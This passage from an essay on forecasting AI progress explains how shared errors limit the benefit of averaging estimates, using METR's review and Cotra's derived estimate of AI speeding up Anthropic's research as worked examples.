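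A review like METR's still deserves some weight, because the reviewers can look for mistakes and omissions in the lab's data. It should reduce the forecaster's uncertainty about bias, in the example from a standard deviation of 8 to perhaps 6, but it shouldn't count as a second measurement. METR also saw other evidence of acceleration, but because of the redactions, readers can't tell how much of it was independent of the index.

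When estimates share only part of their error, averaging helps a little:

variance of the average = s² + u²/n

Here s is the standard deviation of the shared error, u is the standard deviation of each estimate's own error, and n is the number of estimates. If s is 7 and u is 3.9, each estimate has a standard deviation of 8. Averaging three of them lowers the standard deviation only to 7.3, whereas it would fall to 4.6 if their errors were fully independent.

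Further calculations from the same figure can also look like new evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, called METR's report the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years, although she had not seen the unredacted version. She then worked out how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers:

1. Progress in AI comes from computing power and from better algorithms. If computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
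2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so after several months of faster progress the speed-up has to be larger still, perhaps tenfold.

Cotra notes that her tenfold figure is surprisingly close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. The staff's report gives her figure some support because they were judging their own work, not reading a benchmark index. But her figure depends on METR's estimate of a doubling and on her assumptions about how research works. Anthropic's April estimate implied that doubling its pace would take a gain of around fortyfold, far more than the staff reported.

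Taking the median of many forecasts doesn't solve this problem, because a median cancels out the mistakes that forecasters make separately, but not a mistake in a report they have all read. Cotra, for example, thanked Greenblatt, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland for their comments, and all of them make or publish AI forecasts.

The public trend and the lab's claim can share errors too, because public databases include scores that labs reported themselves. If the errors in the worked example had a correlation of 0.5, the best combined estimate would be 70 with a standard deviation of 7.6. The chance of reaching 63% would hardly change, but the chance of reaching 80% would rise from 3% to 9%. With a correlation of 0.8, the public trend would get no weight, because it would add no useful information to the claim.

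Forecasters should trace each figure to its original test or dataset and count each source once. A new test by someone with different data, such as an Epoch AI run on a released model closely related to the internal one, is stronger evidence than several more articles about the lab's announcement.
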